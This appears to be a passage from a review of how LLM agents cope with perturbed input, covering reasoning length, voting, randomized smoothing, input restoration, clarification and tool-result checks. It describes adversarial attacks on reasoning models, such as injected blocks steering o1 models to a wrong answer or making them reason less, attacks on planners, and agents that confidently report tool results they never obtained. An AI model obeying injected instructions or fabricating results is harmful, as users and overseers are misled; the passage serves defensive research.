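When a model writes a new program for every question, the wording matters again. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in school maths problems. The model used three methods: a chain of thought, one Python program per problem, and code that it wrote and ran step by step.

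| Method | Original | Changed | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Kutakh's conclusion that code does not improve robustness is fair, but the evidence that code makes robustness worse is weak. The losses differ by at most 0.4 points, and the differences between the methods are not statistically significant (*p* = 0.096). One problem accounts for about half the gap in newly wrong answers between single programs and chain of thought. In that problem, Allan buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", and it is unclear which number of cannoli this means.

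Other errors show that running code doesn't correct a misreading of the question. One question asks how long Mike spends writing to his pen pals. In all eight copies of the original version, Python did the arithmetic correctly, but the step-by-step method answered six hours instead of three, apparently because it counted the letters he received as well as those he wrote.

Kutakh also cites a test of older models in which programs lost slightly less performance than chains of thought when numbers were changed (11.8% against 14.0%), but more when irrelevant information was included (41% to 44% against 32% to 39%). This would be expected if code prevents mistakes in calculation but not in reading.

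### Separating the planner from the executor

Many agent systems divide the work between language models. A planner breaks the task into steps, an executor carries out each step with tools, and the results go back to the planner. This division can keep a stray sentence in the customer's message from reaching the executor, if the planner doesn't pass it on. The division alone guarantees nothing, because both models still read and write free text.

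Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *PEAR* that a weak planner lowered performance on clean tasks more than a weak executor did, and that attacks on the planner were particularly effective at misleading the system. They also found a trade-off between performance and robustness. They tested deliberate attacks rather than harmless rewording, but rewording that misleads the planner is probably also especially damaging, because a mistake in the plan can affect every later step. A developer with only one strong model, or only one checker, should probably use it on the plan.

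### What structure removes, and its price

| Design | What people must supply | Guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and planner (LLM+P) | Domain file and a worked example | The plan is valid for the translated problem | The translation drops or changes a condition |
| Generate and check (LLM-Modulo) | Checkers with the right rules and state | Every accepted plan passes the checks | A rule is missing, or no plan passes |
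| One program per domain | PDDL for the domain and each problem | Every finished plan is valid for that PDDL | The program never reaches the goal, or takes a very long route |
| Planner and executor | Prompts for both parts | None | A planning error spreads to later steps |

A sound solver or checker prevents failures caused by misleading names in the formal problem and by steps that break a stated rule. Paraphrases, irrelevant sentences and unstated assumptions can still cause errors when a language model translates text into a formal problem. Errors in the data also remain. If the shop's database wrongly lists PayPal as the original payment method, a sound planner will send the refund there even if the translation is perfect.

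The overhead of using a planner depends on the task. Classical planners take little computation to run, but PDDLCoder used about 70 times as many input tokens as direct planning and over four times as many output tokens. Its performance also depended heavily on the model, and with Llama 4 Scout it failed to produce well-formed PDDL for 99 of the 106 problems. Its advantage was clearest on large problems, since direct planning with a chain of thought solved none with more than 100 objects. Some tasks are hard to state formally. Bohnet and colleagues mention holiday plans and meeting schedules, which people usually describe in ordinary language.

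A developer can still check the few actions that matter most without formalizing the whole job. In the refund example, the return tool checked only that the refund account belonged to the customer. If the tool also compared that account with the payment method on the order, it would reject the PayPal refund, regardless of which sentence had misled the agent. Checking that the customer has agreed to the details is harder, because a program would have to interpret the conversation.

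## Longer reasoning, repeated runs and input clean-up

Operators who can't retrain a model or formalize its task can still use more computation when they run it. They can let the model reason for longer, run it several times and take a vote, or clean and check its input.

### Reasoning for longer

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) makes the best-known case for longer reasoning. It tested o1-preview and o1-mini on two-digit additions, two-digit multiplications and harder maths problems. Each prompt contained a marked block of text that the model was supposed to ignore, and an attacker could write anything inside it. The attacker's goal was to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7. One attack filled the block with worked examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second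 language model wrote the text and revised it after each response from the target, up to 25 times.

For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained them against these attacks. In one run, a block contained 22 examples meant to make the model answer 42. The model considered 42, identified the examples as part of the block and correctly answered 66 × 53 = 3,498.

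Longer reasoning did not always help. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often on the longest 5% of reasoning chains than on chains of median length, apparently because the model was stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers could also write text that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to mislead. The test was also easier than most agents' work because the prompt marked the text to ignore, while text like the PayPal sentence reaches an agent unmarked.

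*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar benefits in 12 open-weight models. The researchers controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit, or by adding "Wait" when a model stopped early. QwQ-32B ignored a stray instruction in its data about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. The researchers attribute the improvement to their prompt, which told the model not to follow instructions in the data, so this result also depends on a warning.

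They also point out a risk in long chains. If each token has at least a probability *p* of introducing unwanted content, the chance that it appears somewhere in *L* tokens is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ.

With *p* = 0.01%, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of chains free of such content fell from about 90% to below 20% over that range. These figures don't measure harm directly, because a chain may mention a stray instruction and then reject it. They matter more for agents that call tools while still reasoning, since those agents may act on a bad idea before rejecting it.

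Longer reasoning doesn't replace robust training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation improves robustness more in models that are already robust.

### When more reasoning amplifies a distraction

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added distractions to questions that are otherwise almost impossible to get wrong. A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange", continues with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% with little or no reasoning, but 85% to 90% with long reasoning. When the distraction was Python code instead, its score fell to about 80%. With longer reasoning, OpenAI's o3 scored about the same on the probability version and better on the Python version. In some reasoning traces, a model considered the simple answer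 and then went back to the distraction.

DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but the evidence that longer reasoning caused this is weaker. The researchers let R1 choose how long to reason, sampled five answers per question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. A model that is already confused may write more, and R1 showed no such drop when the researchers requested different lengths. Longer reasoning also did no harm on GSM-IC, an older set of maths problems with irrelevant sentences. It seems to do the most harm when the real question is trivial and the distraction looks difficult.

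The 2026 results are mixed too. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to 11 sets of questions and agent tasks. Distractors written to resemble the question cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. Models reasoned longer and were less accurate as the resemblance increased, although the confusing text could cause both. Giving models tools and a planning loop raised their scores on clean inputs, but with distractors they did worse than the same models without tools.

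Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put typos into 10% of the words in four sets of questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning turned off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning set to high. Some typos changed a digit and therefore the right answer, which accounts for part of both losses. Those typos don't explain why the loss was larger with reasoning, but the samples for GPT-5.4 were small.

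For agents, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models detected tool faults 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Their reasoning budget was only 2,048 tokens, so a larger one might have helped. The results are consistent with the small benefit from reasoning that Romanou and colleagues measured and the mixed effects of thinking mode that Wang and colleagues found.

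Reasoning text can itself distract a model. In the experiment with several unrelated maths problems in one context, open-weight models did worse on the last problem. Another version of the paper, *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), adds measurements of attention. While the models solved the fourth problem, their middle and late layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the first three. This confirms that the models still attend to earlier text, but not that this causes the errors.

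Longer reasoning eventually stops helping, even on clean questions. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 41.4% on hard science questions with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. The final drop is small enough to be noise, but at the largest budget the model changed right answers to wrong ones 2.84 times as often as the reverse. Operators should therefore test several reasoning lengths on perturbed tasks instead of choosing the maximum.

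### Majority voting

Another way to spend computation is to run the agent several times and take the most common answer. If five independent runs are each right with probability *p*, the chance that at least three are right is

Σⱼ C(5, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)⁵⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 3, 4, 5.

Suppose a perturbation lowers *p* from 70% to 40%:

| | One run | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
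| Clean | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Perturbed | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Points lost | 30 | 52 | 83 |

Voting helps when each run is more likely to be right than wrong, and hurts otherwise. In this example, it raises the clean score but makes the agent more brittle. In the table, the right answer needs an outright majority to win. If the most common answer wins instead, the right one can win with 40% of the votes when the wrong answers are all different. But a misleading sentence tends to push every run towards the same wrong answer, such as a refund to PayPal.

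A model run several times on the same input tends to repeat its mistakes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for over 99% of people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. Using five runs instead of one did not reduce the error rate for the worst-predicted group by a statistically detectable amount.

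*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among *N* runs as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*] × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the average correlation between runs. By this measure, *N* correlated runs are worth *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand runs are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) calculates.

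Having different models vote reduces errors, but by an uncertain amount. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured correlations between open-weight models from different families and used them in a mathematical model of voting. In that model, if each voter is right 80% of the time, the error rate falls from 20% to between 4% and 18%, however many vote.

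Choosing the most common answer from several runs is harder still for agents that act on the world, because each run could, for example, send a real refund. The scaffold would have to run, say, five copies in a simulated environment, compare the actions they propose and carry out only one. This costs about five times as much as a single run, and someone has to decide when two different sequences of actions count as the same answer.

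### Voting over rewordings

Giving each run a different wording reduces the problem of a shared input. Suppose a customer has found one of the 5 rewordings in 1,000 on which the agent always fails. If the scaffold replaces the message with five rewordings drawn at random from the full set, the chance that three or more are harmful is about one in a million. In practice, though, a model writes the new wordings from the customer's message, so they will probably keep the PayPal sentence. Rewording therefore protects against an unlucky phrase but not against misleading content. Zaremba and colleagues note that an attacker may also find a message whose paraphrase causes the failure.

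Randomized smoothing turns this idea into a guarantee. It replaces a classifier *f* with

*g*(*x*) = arg max over *c* of P(*f*(*Z*) = *c*),

where *Z* is a randomly altered copy of the text *x* and *c* is a possible answer. In other words, *g* gives the answer that wins a vote over all the altered copies. *SAFER* (2020) alters the copies by substituting words at random. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) hides words and has the language model fill the gaps. The guarantee, called a certificate, is that *g* will give the same answer after any change up to a stated size. *Text-CRS* (2023) calls that size the certified radius.

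A small example shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose a message has 40 words and each copy shows a random 10 of them. If an attacker replaces one word, that word is visible in a quarter of the copies, and the rest are unchanged. An answer that had more than 75% of the votes therefore still has more than half. For *d* replaced words, the share of affected copies is

Δ = 1 − C(40 − *d*, 10)/C(40, 10),

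and the answer is safe if its original share exceeds 50% + Δ. Δ is 25% for one word, 44% for two and 59% for three, so this method can never certify three. Showing more words would make the message easier to understand but weaken the guarantee. In practice, the vote share is an estimate from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a certified answer can still be wrong. It also covers replacing "don't" with "do", which should change the answer. A certificate for replaced words does not cover an added sentence. These methods were also built for classifiers with a fixed list of answers, whereas an agent produces a series of tool calls. *CluCERT* (2025) still describes smoothing for text as limited, and certification as computationally demanding because it requires so many model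 calls.

### Restoring a damaged input

Cleaning the text once takes less computation than voting over many versions. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful edits to the instructions of three text-classification tasks, then asked the model to restore each instruction before using it. They tested two small, old models, Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large.

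| Method | Reduction in relative degradation |
|---|---|
| Vote over several rewritten instructions | 33.3% |
| Restore once | 41.7% |
| Restore up to five times | 44.3% |
| Restore repeatedly with a model trained for it | 59.2% |

Restoring the input once cut the loss from misspellings from 7.7% to 1.6%, but the loss from replaced words fell only from 17.4% to 13.0%. A misspelling such as "Evaluane" has an obvious correction, whereas a wrong word that is spelled correctly may not look like an error.

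Zhu and colleagues tried restoring whole questions, with worse results. When Llama 3.1 8B repaired typos in reading-comprehension questions, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. On maths problems, the same method recovered half the accuracy lost to mistyped letters but none of the accuracy lost to swapped ones. Spell-checking helped in two of four tests and hurt in the other two. Each test had only 100 questions, so most of the differences amount to a few answers, but the drop to 13% is far too large to be chance.

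Input clean-up cannot reliably correct numbers, because if a typo turns 12 into 21, nothing in the new number shows that it is wrong. A shop could reasonably let a model tidy the wording of a request, but the model should leave names, amounts and order numbers unchanged, and the shop should check them against its records.

Removing irrelevant text is also hard. Lee and colleagues tested special prompts and three methods for reorganizing the context, and found little benefit. The reorganizing methods used language models, which left in some distractions and sometimes removed information needed for the task.

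### Asking the user

An agent can't recover missing information by cleaning up its input, so it may have to ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that giving agents the details they requested would raise success by an average of 15.3 percentage points on tasks with unclear or missing goals. When the goal was missing altogether, this would use about 17,800 extra tokens. Clarification would do little to stop agents from violating constraints, perhaps because they seldom ask about rules they don't know exist.

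Asking more questions doesn't always help. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and gained the most overall, but it gained the least per question on two of three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro asked questions in only 18% of its runs on simulated office work and had the highest gain per question of any model on any benchmark. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that excess questions in software tasks can waste the user's time without improving the result. The answers to those questions also add irrelevant text to the context, which is another perturbation.

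A test of clarification therefore has to include requests that are already clear. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask useful questions, includes such requests. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure but would annoy customers with unnecessary questions.

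### Cross-checking tool results

Asking the customer won't reveal a false database record, so the agent has to check the tool's result. A general reminder to check may not be enough. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that adding a line telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result did not change how often it noticed faults. Warnings helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 considerably in an earlier experiment, so the effect depends on the model or the wording.

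Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied what makes a check work. Their agents analysed small tables using tools that sometimes returned plausible but false results, such as the right revenue figure attached to the wrong store. The tables stayed correct, so the agent could always have found the right answer. On 118 tasks with a GPT model, the false results lowered success by 26 to 39 points, depending on the scaffold.

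Tao and Yin then compared an explicit check with an ordinary second attempt in which the agent was not told the first answer. This control matters because a second attempt may succeed just by calling the tool again after the fault has gone. The ordinary second attempt helped when only the first result was false. When the fault could recur, agents sometimes checked, received another false result and accepted the wrong answer. Repeating a call is therefore a good way to detect a temporary fault, but detecting a persistent one requires a different source.

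A second model can check the agent's work. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with tool faults ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. Typically, the agent had accepted faulty data on first receiving it, before any retry. A monitor that compared the agent's work with the actual tool outputs and told it what to correct reduced these fabrications and increased correct recoveries. But a monitor that reads only the tool output can also accept a false result if it is plausible.

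The scaffold should also control when checks happen. The agent in the audit by Xu and colleagues hardly ever expressed doubt, so a check that depends on the agent's doubt would seldom happen. The shop could instead require a check before every refund, comparing the order record with the payment company's record of the sale. This adds one tool call to each refund and none to the many conversations in which no money moves.
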